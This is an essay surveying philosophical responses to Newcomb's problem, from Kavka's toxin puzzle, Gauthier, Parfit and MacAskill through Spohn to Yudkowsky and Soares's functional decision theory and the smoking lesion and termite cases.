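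You can't win the million by planning to form the intention, collect the money and pour the toxin away, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink. Nor can you form the intention now and drop it in the morning, since you can't intend to do something while planning to change your mind about it. In Kavka's telling, your son, a Pentagon strategist, then suggests binding yourself to drink. You could arrange to sign over all your assets to your least favorite political party, or to have a hitman kill you, if you don't drink. But your daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract and finds that it rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

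Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, so one cannot form it at will. You have a strong reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you know now that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to *drink* it and a good reason not to. Similarly, a large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not enable you to believe it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement among philosophers who discuss the case that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention.

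Nadia is in much the same position if she has no means of binding herself. She knows that on Friday, when the contents of the box are already settled, she will by CDT's standard have a reason to take both boxes and none to take only one. She can tell herself on Monday that she will take one box, but she doesn't believe it, and the scanner will probably classify her as a two-boxer. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, concludes from both puzzles that one can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it.

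The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays for the act it forecasts. Someone muddled enough to sincerely intend at midnight to drink the toxin, who then changes their mind over breakfast, keeps the million and stays well. If Nadia were muddled in that way, a good predictor would foresee both her sincere intention on Wednesday and her change of mind on Friday, and would leave the box empty.

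Kavka's difficulty also arises only for someone who expects to have no reason to do the act. An EDT agent expects that on Friday she will judge taking one closed box to be the better choice. She can therefore intend it on Monday as easily as she can intend to have lunch, without a friend or contract to hold her to it. Using the toxin puzzle against one-boxers in general would therefore beg the question. The puzzle shows why a two-boxer can't get the million merely by intending to take one box.

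*The philosopher's paradox* (Hoefer, Viger and Viger 2019) objects to separating the earlier intention from the later act. It holds that a rational person's states of mind cohere over time, and compares a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already left. The comparison fits Kavka's puzzle well. A golfer who plans to stop the club at the moment of contact will hit a worse shot, just as someone who plans to pour the toxin away won't intend to drink it. But if the golfer hits the ball properly and then stops, the ball still flies on. A two-boxer can grant that the follow-through is part of a good swing and still ask what it would achieve on this occasion. Defenders of resolute choice, who think that a rational agent carries out a plan it was rational to adopt, have an answer, but they need more than the analogy to support it.

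### One problem at two times

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to adopt in advance but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. Halperin, in *Newcomb’s problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, argues that the puzzle is only an instance of this. On this reading, it is correct both to commit to one box before the prediction and to take both boxes when choosing afterwards. The right answer therefore depends on when the agent asks, and the paradox comes from confusing the two times.

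Halperin's model is a monetary policy problem that Kydland and Prescott made famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A central bank wants firms and workers to expect stable prices. Once they have set wages on that expectation, the bank can raise employment by unexpectedly expanding the money supply. But firms and workers anticipate the expansion and set wages to match, so the bank produces inflation without raising employment.

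Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, treats this as a practical case of Newcomb's problem. The bank's four possible outcomes line up with the agent's:

| | The public expects no expansion (full box) | The public expects expansion (empty box) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't expand (take one box) | No change: second best | Recession: worst |
| Expand (take both boxes) | Higher employment: best | Inflation: third best |

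Expansion is better for the central bank whatever the public expects, so a bank that decides afresh every time will expand. The public predicts this, and the bank gets its third-best outcome. If it could bind itself to a rule against expansion before the public formed its expectations, it would get its second-best. According to Halperin, the economists Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter had already pointed out the similarity to Newcomb's problem in 1982.

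A real central bank will face the same choice again next year, so it may hold back today to win the public's trust. Halperin asks the reader to exclude repeated choices and reputation from Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses once, the choice is cut off from the rest of her life, and nobody will ever treat her differently because of it. Halperin says that once she faces the choice, one-boxing gives up money.

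The outcomes are ranked the same way in both problems, but the analogy doesn't settle what to choose at the boxes. Economists who say that the bank will want to expand hold the public's expectations fixed while they vary the bank's action. CDT compares acts this way, and a one-boxer rejects that method for Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who faces a closed box wants to take one box on Monday and still wants to on Friday, so her preferences are consistent and she hasn't confused the two times. Halperin attributes both answers to textbook expected utility theory and admits to being unable to work out what the distinction between CDT and EDT would mean in economics, but Friday's answer depends on that distinction. The time-consistency reading accurately describes what happens to an agent who follows CDT, but it doesn't show that she is right to follow it.

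Halperin charitably interprets people who devise new decision theories as wanting a theory that never leaves an agent wishing she had committed herself in advance. Halperin calls this aim "a fool's errand" but concedes that nobody has proved it impossible. Restricting the agent's preferences, or the situations she may meet, could remove the problem, but Halperin doubts that any theory could remove it for all preferences and situations. A reader who replied to Halperin's post thought this left the practical question open. Someone who writes an AI program is in Nadia's position on Monday and can agree that the program should one-box, but she still has to work out which general method of deciding would lead it to do so.

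Burgess had defended a similar pair of answers in 2004 but was more exact about when the answer changes. It changes once the predictor has gathered the information for the forecast, which may be some time before the predictor makes the forecast or fills the box. Until then, the agent can influence whether the million goes in, so she should commit to one box. After that, she should take both. Burgess argues that the one-boxer's high expected winnings rest on evidence that the agent would have only if she took one box. She doesn't have that evidence while she is still deliberating, and on the evidence she does have, her expected winnings are $1,000 higher if she takes both boxes.

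The exact timing of the deadline matters to an agent who doesn't know whether it has passed. Suppose Nadia isn't sure whether the predictor has scanned her yet. Binding herself gains her $979,000 on average if the scan is still to come, and costs her $1,000 if it is over. If s is the probability that the scan is still to come, the expected value of binding in dollars is 979,000 × s − 1,000 × (1 − s), which is positive as long as s is greater than 1 in 980. Under CDT, she should therefore bind herself even when she is 99% sure that she is too late. At the boxes on Friday, she knows that the scan is over, so s is zero and under CDT she should take both.

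## The view that a good disposition makes the act rational

Suppose Nadia never bound herself to take one box, but has always been the kind of person who would. The predictor's scan detected this on Wednesday, so on Friday a million dollars is very probably waiting for her. Two-boxers agree that this is a good disposition to have. Several philosophers go further and hold that because the disposition is good, acting on it is rational too, so Nadia is rational to leave the thousand dollars behind.

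Pruss (2010) imagines a two-boxer named Tamara who, like Joyce's Rachel, would have been richer if she had been disposed to one-box, but not if she had merely taken one box. A causal theorist might say that she should have the disposition to one-box and still take both boxes.

### Comparing dispositions, plans and policies

The moral philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit you more. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he proposes a criterion that Greene takes as a model for later theories. Under this criterion, a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

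Using this criterion, Nadia compares being a one-boxer with being a two-boxer and finds that one-boxers can expect far more money. She takes one box because a person with the better disposition does. She never compares the two acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, a comparison that favors two-boxing.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives a different argument, using a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbor's the week after. Both would do better harvesting together, but he will help her only if he expects her to help him in return. She is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about him, so once her own crops are in, helping him would only make her worse off. He knows this, so he doesn't help her. She can't deceive him, because she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity. Nor can she sincerely assure him that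 she will help while believing that, when the time comes, she will have sufficient reason not to.

Gauthier's solution is to judge whole courses of action. The farmer can choose to give a sincere assurance and then keep it. She might give one and later break it, but she can't *choose* that combination in advance, because an assurance she plans to break isn't sincere. Of the courses she can choose, giving the assurance and keeping it is the best, and Gauthier thinks this gives her sufficient reason to turn up at her neighbor's harvest. He considers the suggestion that this reason might weaken in the fortnight after she gives the assurance, and replies that if she knew it would, she couldn't give the assurance.

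Nadia can apply this to the boxes if she hears about them on Monday. The best course she can choose is to intend to take one box and then take it. This is harder to apply to someone who first hears of the predictor on Friday, because she formed no intention before the scan and so has no course of action to complete. The 1986 criterion still covers her, since a person can have a disposition without having chosen it.

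In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen has the agent compare plans. Theorists of sequential choice often recommend "sophisticated" choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later, discards any plan she expects to abandon, and picks the best of the rest. If Nadia follows CDT, she discards the plan to take one box because she expects to take both on Friday. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best on Monday and carries it out on Friday because she adopted it. She hasn't bound herself, since she could still take the thousand. Greene quotes McClennen's description of his theory as a case "for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

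In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher returns to Gauthier's original idea and tries to repair its formulation. The agent compares dispositions by their expected effects from a time when they can still influence the outcome, which in Newcomb's problem means before the predictor examines her. From that point, a disposition to one-box helps cause the million to be in the box, so she acts on it. Fisher doesn't think intuitions about cases give a strong reason to prefer this theory to CDT. He argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality.

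Meacham proposes a rule that needs no earlier plan and no resolve. The agent compares policies that cover every decision problem she might face. Write c₀ for her initial probabilities, before she has learned anything, and u₀ for her initial values. The "cohesive expected utility" of a policy S is then

CoEU(S) = Σ c₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

where the sum runs over the ways w that the world might turn out. One can read c₀(w : S) evidentially, as the probability of w given that she follows S, or causally, as how likely w would be if she followed it. She finds the policy with the highest score and does whatever it prescribes for her present situation. This amounts to doing what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to, so she takes one box even if she first hears of the predictor on Friday.

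The obvious objection is that the agent should act on her current beliefs. Meacham answers that the policies already account for what she learns, because they can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Only the scoring of the policies depends on her initial beliefs. If the critic defines a reasonable act as one with the highest expected utility on current beliefs, the objection assumes the standard theory.

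Cohesive theory has awkward results too. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The policy of going and staying sober scores best, so by the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. The causal version also fails to get an agent the million if the predictor made its forecast before she was born, because CDT gives her no reason to bind herself in that case. Fisher's theory has a similar problem, since the agent had no dispositions to compare before her birth.

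### Deciding before the prediction

All these theories replace CDT, or at least apply it to something other than acts. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976 and accepted the usual reply that one can't help it if someone rewards irrationality, but that reply eventually began to sound "self-pitying" to him.

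His argument starts from the predictor's record. The act doesn't cause the prediction and the prediction doesn't cause the act, so if the two nearly always match, they must have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had taken this to be some earlier feature of the agent, which influences her act only by way of the beliefs and desires from which she decides:

earlier feature → prediction

earlier feature → state from which she decides → act

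Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, the earlier feature tells her nothing more about what she will do, and her act is no longer evidence about the prediction. Spohn makes the state from which she decides the common cause itself:

state from which she decides → prediction

state from which she decides → act

Every arrow in this graph is an ordinary cause running forward in time. If deciding on one box leads the predictor to put in the million, CDT recommends deciding on one box. Spohn then removes the deciding state from the graph, leaving the act, the prediction and the money. He draws an arrow from the act to the prediction to preserve the information that they have a common cause. He calls this a "shadow arrow", a trace of the removed state, though it looks like backward causation.

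Spohn supports this with three stories about smoking. In the first, as in real life, smoking causes cancer, so one shouldn't smoke. In the second, which is familiar to decision theorists, smoking is harmless, and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't change her genes. In the third, which Spohn adds, the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He says a rational person in that story would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

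That "hence" is doubtful. In this story cigarettes do no harm, so someone who already has the desire gains nothing by refusing one. Spohn has a good argument against being in the state that leads to smoking, but it supports not smoking only if a reason against the state is also a reason against the act. He could reply that choosing the act just is forming the state. This is plausible when the agent decides before the damage occurs, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle, where Spohn thinks one can decide before midnight to drink and refuse to reconsider. But an agent who has really ruled out reconsidering has come close to binding herself.

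In Newcomb's problem, the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, you may never have thought about whether polar bears live in Africa, yet you already believed that they don't. Spohn admits that his suggestion sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

Hoefer and colleagues propose an amendment that treats the decision as a process, beginning when the predictor interviews the agent and ending when she takes her box or boxes. The common cause is the first stage of that process, so she need not have already made up her mind. She may change it several times after the interview.

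Hoefer and colleagues use an example to show what they think the dominance argument leaves out. A game-show contestant falls ill just before airtime, and a friend takes her place. The predictor never examined the friend, who should obviously take both boxes. Hoefer and colleagues complain that two-boxers treat the original contestant as if she were the substitute. The two do differ, because only the contestant's choice is evidence about what is in the box. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that neither of them can change the contents, which is all that matters under CDT.

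Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to both accounts on the grounds that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. In his statement of the problem, the participant has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, with pencil and paper if she likes. She is free to change her mind in the ordinary sense of "free", which doesn't require her choice to be undetermined. Neal considers this time essential because any thinking she did before the prediction could have influenced the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then agree.

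This seriously weakens Spohn's account. Suppose Nadia arrives on Friday inclined to take one box, then spends an hour reading Lewis's paper and decides to take both. She made that decision on Friday, so it didn't cause anything the scanner found on Wednesday. Hoefer and colleagues can say that Wednesday's scan showed she would be open to Lewis's arguments, so the predictor left the box empty. That is probably right. But the scanner detected her openness to persuasion, and she wasn't persuaded until Friday. Calling the whole sequence one process doesn't give its last stage any influence over its first. To justify one-boxing, Hoefer and colleagues must either count her final choice as a reason because it is good evidence, as EDT does, or hold that the rationality of the early stage extends to the late one.

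### From disposition to act

All these arguments need some version of a *transfer premise*, the claim that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to do the acts that express it. Gauthier's 1986 criterion and Fisher's theory use it in this form. McClennen needs to infer the rationality of a step from that of the plan it completes, Meacham the rationality of an act from that of the policy that prescribes it, and Spohn the rationality of an act from that of the deciding state. The fact that one-boxers win more money doesn't support the premise, because two-boxers already agree that the disposition pays.

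Derek Parfit attacked the premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with cases of what he called rational irrationality, and returned to them in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) in light of Gauthier's replies. In one, which Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. It is rational for the man to take a drug that will make him temporarily insane, because threats will then be useless against him and the robber will probably leave. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

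Gauthier objected that the mad acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but it still comes from the best disposition for the man to have at that moment, so on Gauthier's view it is rational. Parfit finds this hard to believe. He thinks the man was rational to make himself irrational, but that what he did afterwards was irrational.

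A one-boxer could answer that the robber doesn't care about manuscripts. Burning them is a side effect of a useful state, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays people for the very act they are disposed to do. The transfer premise might hold when it is limited to cases like Newcomb's, but Parfit has another case of that kind. Two people are stranded on a desert island, and neither can hide what he is like. One has a bomb and makes a practice of carrying out his threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other man's only defense is to become someone who ignores threats. He succeeds, and this is the best disposition he could have. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

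Gauthier first held that acting on a disposition is rational if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He accepted that the threatened man should therefore refuse and die. He later added that the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition improved his life, which the bomb threat seems to rule out. In reply, Parfit imagined that the disposition had saved the man's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did improve his life, so even the amended view implies that it is rational for him to withhold the coconut and be blown up minutes before his rescue.

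Parfit suggests that Gauthier could revise his view again and require that the disposition be making the man's life go better *at the time he acts*. The man can then rationally hand over the coconut. But under the same requirement, Nadia should take both boxes, because by Friday her disposition can do her no more good and will only cost her a thousand dollars. Parfit notices the same problem with promises, since being trustworthy helps a person get into an agreement but may not help her once the other side has done its part.

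Nadia's position differs from the threatened man's, since he can see that keeping his disposition will kill him, while she believes that hers has made her rich at a trivial cost. Her act is therefore much less alarming than his, but this difference doesn't explain why a past benefit should count as a reason to do something now.

Gauthier argued for the premise. His original argument began from the ordinary view that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. He claimed it would be better for us to believe instead that acts are rational when they come from the best dispositions. On the ordinary view, it is therefore rational to adopt that belief, and he concluded that the belief is true. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two conflict, and if the ordinary view is false, it doesn't matter what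 follows from it. He later stopped relying on the ordinary view, but Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument still shows at most that the belief would be useful to have.

### Judging the disposition and the act separately

If the transfer premise fails, one can still say everything favorable about Nadia's disposition. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) recommends a systematic way to do this. He suggests applying the same test to acts, characters, motives, sets of rules and anything else philosophers evaluate, so that the right one is always the one with the highest expected utility. When the expectations are causal, he calls the result global CDT.

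MacAskill's own example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under Global CDT, defecting can be the right act and being a cooperator the right way to be, provided that other people can tell what a player is like or that her past conduct affects her later opportunities. For Nadia, the right disposition to have on Wednesday is to one-box, and the right act on Friday is to two-box. MacAskill doesn't like the phrase "rational irrationality" for this, because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. On his view, the act is simply irrational, though it comes from a rational disposition.

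A commenter on a 2026 post by Schmied reconciles CDT and FDT in much the same way. The commenter treats CDT as a theory of which act is rational and FDT as a theory of which decision procedure is rational, and considers it naive to assume that the two answers must agree.

The example of Gauthier's farmer suggests a problem with stopping there. Suppose that on Monday an adviser tells Nadia to be a one-boxer when the predictor scans her and then to take both boxes on Friday. She can't adopt this as a plan, just as the farmer can't choose to give a sincere assurance and break it. If she intends to take both boxes, she isn't a one-boxer, and the scanner will probably detect that. Each half of the advice makes sense, but almost nobody facing a good predictor will manage to follow both.

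Parfit concedes that nobody can always do what is rational. If Nadia acquires the better disposition, she will later do something irrational, and if she doesn't, she has already failed to do something rational. On the ordinary view, it is still better to waste a thousand dollars on Friday than to lose a million on Wednesday, so she should make herself a one-boxer if she can. Gauthier might say that she can't, so long as she believes that one-boxing is irrational. The man who took the drug is a counterexample, although Parfit grants that a disposition to do what one thinks irrational may often be harder to acquire.

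So the adviser has a consistent answer for Monday, but his advice for Friday is peculiar, because Nadia won't follow it if she really has become a one-boxer. Most people who do follow it will find that the predictor left their box empty. MacAskill can reply that a standard for judging acts need not be useful as advice. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. This reply removes the inconsistency, but Nadia still could not have used the two-boxer's judgment of her act on Friday to get the million.

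However, the complaint applies only to someone who knows about the predictor before the scan. A person who first hears of the predictor when she is standing at the boxes can no longer acquire a disposition in time. Under global CDT, the only advice for her is to take both boxes, and she can follow it without contradicting anything else she has been told.

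## Choosing the output of the procedure that the predictor models

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even someone who first hears of the predictor when she is standing at the boxes should take only the closed box. They think two-boxers misdescribe what she is choosing. If the predictor accurately models how she decides, her deliberation and its forecast will reach the same answer, and she should decide as if she were choosing that answer for both. Their argument doesn't defend her act by first defending her disposition.

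### Playing against a twin

Their first example has no predictor in it. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms with no way to communicate, and each must either cooperate or defect. Each cares only about her own winnings. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are these:

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
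| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These figures match those in Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

An agent who follows CDT notes that her choice has no effect on her twin, and that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. She therefore defects, her twin defects for the same reason, and they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent notes that her twin is reasoning exactly as she is, so they will either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or both defect and get $1,000 each. She prefers the $1,000,000, so she cooperates.

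The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Suppose ten people can each pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each will receive $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know this about one another, Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to vote unless each is already convinced that the other nine will. Ten FDT agents all vote, and each finishes $999,000 ahead. Each votes because it realizes that the others are working through the same problem in the same way, so no altruism is needed.

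Neal, who defends CDT, rejects similarity between players as a reason to cooperate. If players come from one population and meet at random, cooperators earn $1,000 less on average than defectors. Cooperators can do better if there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and each player meets someone from her own group, because a cooperator is then more likely to be in a cooperative group and so to meet another cooperator. Neal would still defect, because a player has no control over which group she belongs to. He attributes any discomfort about this to a moral intuition against the complete selfishness that the problem assumes.

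That is a good reason not to treat every similar person as a twin. It is a weaker objection to the original example, where the two players share a whole course of reasoning and not just a background that makes cooperation more common. FDT therefore needs a way to distinguish shared reasoning from a mere tendency to act alike.

### Two calculators and a sum

Yudkowsky and Soares think of a decision procedure as a physical system that carries out a fixed mathematical function. The function takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. Like any mathematical function, it always returns the same act for the same beliefs and goals.

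If someone types 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe, both display 7336. Neither display affects the other, but anyone who sees one can be fairly sure what the other shows. The agent facing the boxes and the predictor's model of her are like these calculators. The model might be a picture in the predictor's mind, some notes on paper or a computer simulation. It doesn't have to resemble her brain, as long as it gives the right answer about what someone with her beliefs and goals would conclude.

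The match doesn't have to be perfect. A cosmic ray might strike one calculator and change its display, and a predictor's notes might leave out something that matters. Errors like these weaken the connection without removing it, so a predictor who is right 99% of the time can still be a good guide.

When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the term to distinguish this relation from ordinary causation and from mere correlation. In their example, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. Her writing depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the sum had come out differently. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen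 to be pink, there is no subjunctive dependence between their colors, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

Two calculators can give the same sum without a shared cause. Any two calculators on Earth have some history in common, but a working calculator at the far end of the universe, made by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also give 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, or on whether it exists apart from the machines that compute it.

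This gives FDT an advantage over Spohn's defense of one-boxing, which required the agent to have been in the deciding state before the prediction. Neal objected that Nadia might change her mind on Friday, long after Wednesday's scan. FDT doesn't require anything that exists on Friday to have existed on Wednesday. A teacher can work out the answer to a sum before a pupil starts it, and can even predict where a particular pupil will go wrong and then correct himself. Similarly, if a good enough predictor knows or guesses that Nadia will read Lewis's paper on Friday, it can foresee that the paper will persuade her.

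### What CDT and FDT change when they compare options

To compare two acts, an agent has to imagine doing each, and she will do at most one. So she needs a rule for what else to change in the scenario she imagines. Yudkowsky and Soares state such rules using an operation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operation *do*(X = x) sets the variable X to x, recalculates everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest of the graph alone.

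Write V for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation. Each theory recommends the act a that maximizes its own version of that expectation:

EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

The agent's model of the world includes a variable, FDT(P, G), that represents what her decision procedure returns given her probabilities P and her graph G.

EDT has no use for the graph. The agent treats her act as a piece of news and updates everything correlated with it. In CDT she intervenes on the act itself. Her graph for Newcomb's problem looks like this:

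her predisposition → prediction → contents of the box → money

her predisposition → act → money

Setting the act cuts it off from her predisposition. The prediction isn't downstream of the act, so its probabilities stay as they were. In FDT the output of her procedure takes the place of the predisposition:

output of her procedure → prediction → contents of the box → money

output of her procedure → act → money

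An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, so her act and the prediction change together. Like CDT, FDT holds fixed whatever the intervention doesn't affect. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the difference between the theories using the philosophical distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a word and its printed occurrences. A CDT agent imagines changing one token, her own act, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the type.

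FDT can appear in its own formula without making it circular, because the agent can name a variable without knowing its value, just as a pupil can write "let x be the answer" before solving an equation. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

CDT and FDT calculate expected value the same way, so one could wonder whether FDT is a new decision theory. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, quotes a correspondent who thinks it may not be. On this view, people's decision theories are fine, but people don't know how to formalize problems that contain very good predictors, and FDT shows them how. A two-boxer would not accept that Newcomb's problem needs a new formalization. She thinks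 the correct one already treats the act as the variable to set, and it favors taking both boxes.

### The calculation at 99%

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She has made no earlier promise and had never heard of the predictor before today. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she believes it works by modelling her reasoning.

First she supposes that her procedure returns "one box". She then takes only the closed box, which the predictor has very probably foreseen and so filled, and her expected winnings are $990,000. Next she supposes that it returns "two boxes". She then takes both, the predictor has very probably left the closed one empty, and her expected winnings are $11,000.

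Fiona takes one box. EDT yields the same two figures, although the original paper mistakenly gives the EDT agent $999,000 for one-boxing. An EDT agent uses the correlation between act and prediction whatever its cause, while Fiona uses it only because she thinks that both depend on her procedure.

Having followed this reasoning, Fiona is almost certain that she will take one box, so she thinks it about 99% likely that the million is already there. A natural objection is that she should now take the thousand in the other box as well.

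To assess that option, she has to suppose that her procedure, starting from everything she now believes, returns "two boxes". The predictor modelled the whole procedure, including any second thoughts at the end, so in this scenario it foresaw them and probably left the box empty. The scenario is still worth only $11,000. Her confidence that the box is full applies to the actual world, in which she leaves the thousand behind, so she can't carry it over unchanged into a scenario in which she takes the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares liken such scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which she throws away after comparing her options.

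Someone who always pays her electricity bill is confident that the lights will stay on next month. She doesn't infer that she may as well keep the money, because her confidence rests on her paying. Fiona's confidence in the million likewise rests on her one-boxing, so it is no argument for switching unless one has already assumed that the million would still be there if she switched. A two-boxer will reply that paying the bill causes the lights to stay on, while leaving the thousand doesn't cause the million to be there. That difference is real, so the example doesn't show that Fiona is right to one-box.

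Fiona doesn't believe that her choice affects the past, either. She can accept all of ordinary physics and agree that no signal travels from her to the predictor's earlier forecast. If a teacher works out a sum on Monday and a pupil gets the same answer on Friday, the pupil hasn't influenced the teacher's answer.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post replying to critics of FDT, describes a variation in which the agent locks in her choice first. The predictor then runs its model of her, without looking at what she chose, and fills the box or leaves it empty. Since this happens after the choice, the agent can't be influencing the past. The model performs the same calculation, with the same result, as it would have an hour earlier. A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because her act doesn't cause the model's result. So FDT and CDT would disagree about Newcomb's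 problem even if the prediction came last.

The post concludes that a CDT agent "simply can't credit the existence of reliable predictors of itself". That goes too far, since a two-boxer can accept the predictor's whole record and still hold the contents of the box fixed when she compares her options. The comparison with calculators explains why the act and the prediction match, which she doesn't deny, but it doesn't show that the match is a reason for her to take one box.

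### The smoking lesion

Two-boxers have a well-known argument for ignoring such matches. It uses a story that Spohn also discussed, in which smoking is harmless and a single condition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In this version, the condition is a lesion that raises the chance of a fatal cancer from 1% to 99%. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

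Smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. If nearly all smokers have it and nearly all abstainers don't, then under EDT abstaining is worth about $990,000 and smoking about $11,000, the same values as one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But abstaining doesn't improve her health. Under CDT she uses the same chance of cancer for both options, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead, as two-boxing does, and she smokes.

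In both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, something the agent's act can't influence determines whether she gets the equivalent of a million dollars, and she then chooses whether to accept a sure thousand. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent has to treat the two cases alike. If it is foolish to give up smoking to avoid a lesion she either has or lacks, it is also foolish to leave the thousand dollars.

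Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the cases differ, and they think even a CDT agent's choices show this. They imagine offering her two binding commitments: one to take a single box, which takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast, and one to give up smoking, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first at once because it makes the million far more likely. She turns down the second because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky had described this test in 2010, and it draws on a point Burgess made in 2004.

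The test works because the predictor models how Fiona decides, while her decision procedure has no effect on the lesion. If her procedure returned a different answer, the predictor's model would too, but whether she has the lesion would not change. Her graph for the lesion problem therefore has no arrow from the output of her procedure to cancer. She uses the same probability of cancer for both options, and smokes. She also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, although Gibbard and Harper had ruled out combining these two choices.

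Burgess, however, was a two-boxer, and he could accept the test without changing his mind. Both commitments are offered while there is still time to influence the prediction. The CDT agent's preference between them shows that the prediction depends on how she will decide, but not that this matters once the prediction has been made. The test does undermine the argument by analogy, because the foolishness of giving up smoking is no longer enough to establish that one-boxing is foolish.

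Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lesion is also a poor example for other reasons. If it works by making people love smoking, an agent who notices that she would love a cigarette already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking one gives her no further evidence. The problem therefore works only if she doesn't know her own desires. And if she lived among people who all followed EDT, none of them would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. They discuss the example only because of its place in the history of the subject, and think philosophers should abandon it.

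They prefer a case that doesn't depend on ignorance of oneself. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. He writes her a letter asking for $1,000, and sends it only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. He explains all this in the letter, and she receives it.

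Given that the letter has come, paying would be excellent news, because it would mean that there are no termites. So an EDT agent pays, however well she knows herself, and anyone who can predict her can reliably get money out of her. A CDT agent refuses, since paying won't remove any termites. Fiona also refuses, but she thinks that if her procedure had returned "pay", this would have affected whether the letter came, though not the state of the house. Using the same formula in both problems, she therefore agrees with EDT about the closed box and with CDT about the termites.

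### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

All this assumes that Fiona can make sense of supposing that her procedure returns something other than what it does. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function and its output for her beliefs and goals is "one box", then "it returns two boxes" is false in every possible situation, just as "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*, and FDT requires Fiona to evaluate one every time she considers an option she won't take.

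Schwarz points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. But in such proofs they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Reasoning like this, Fiona would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square, so she could no longer compare her options.

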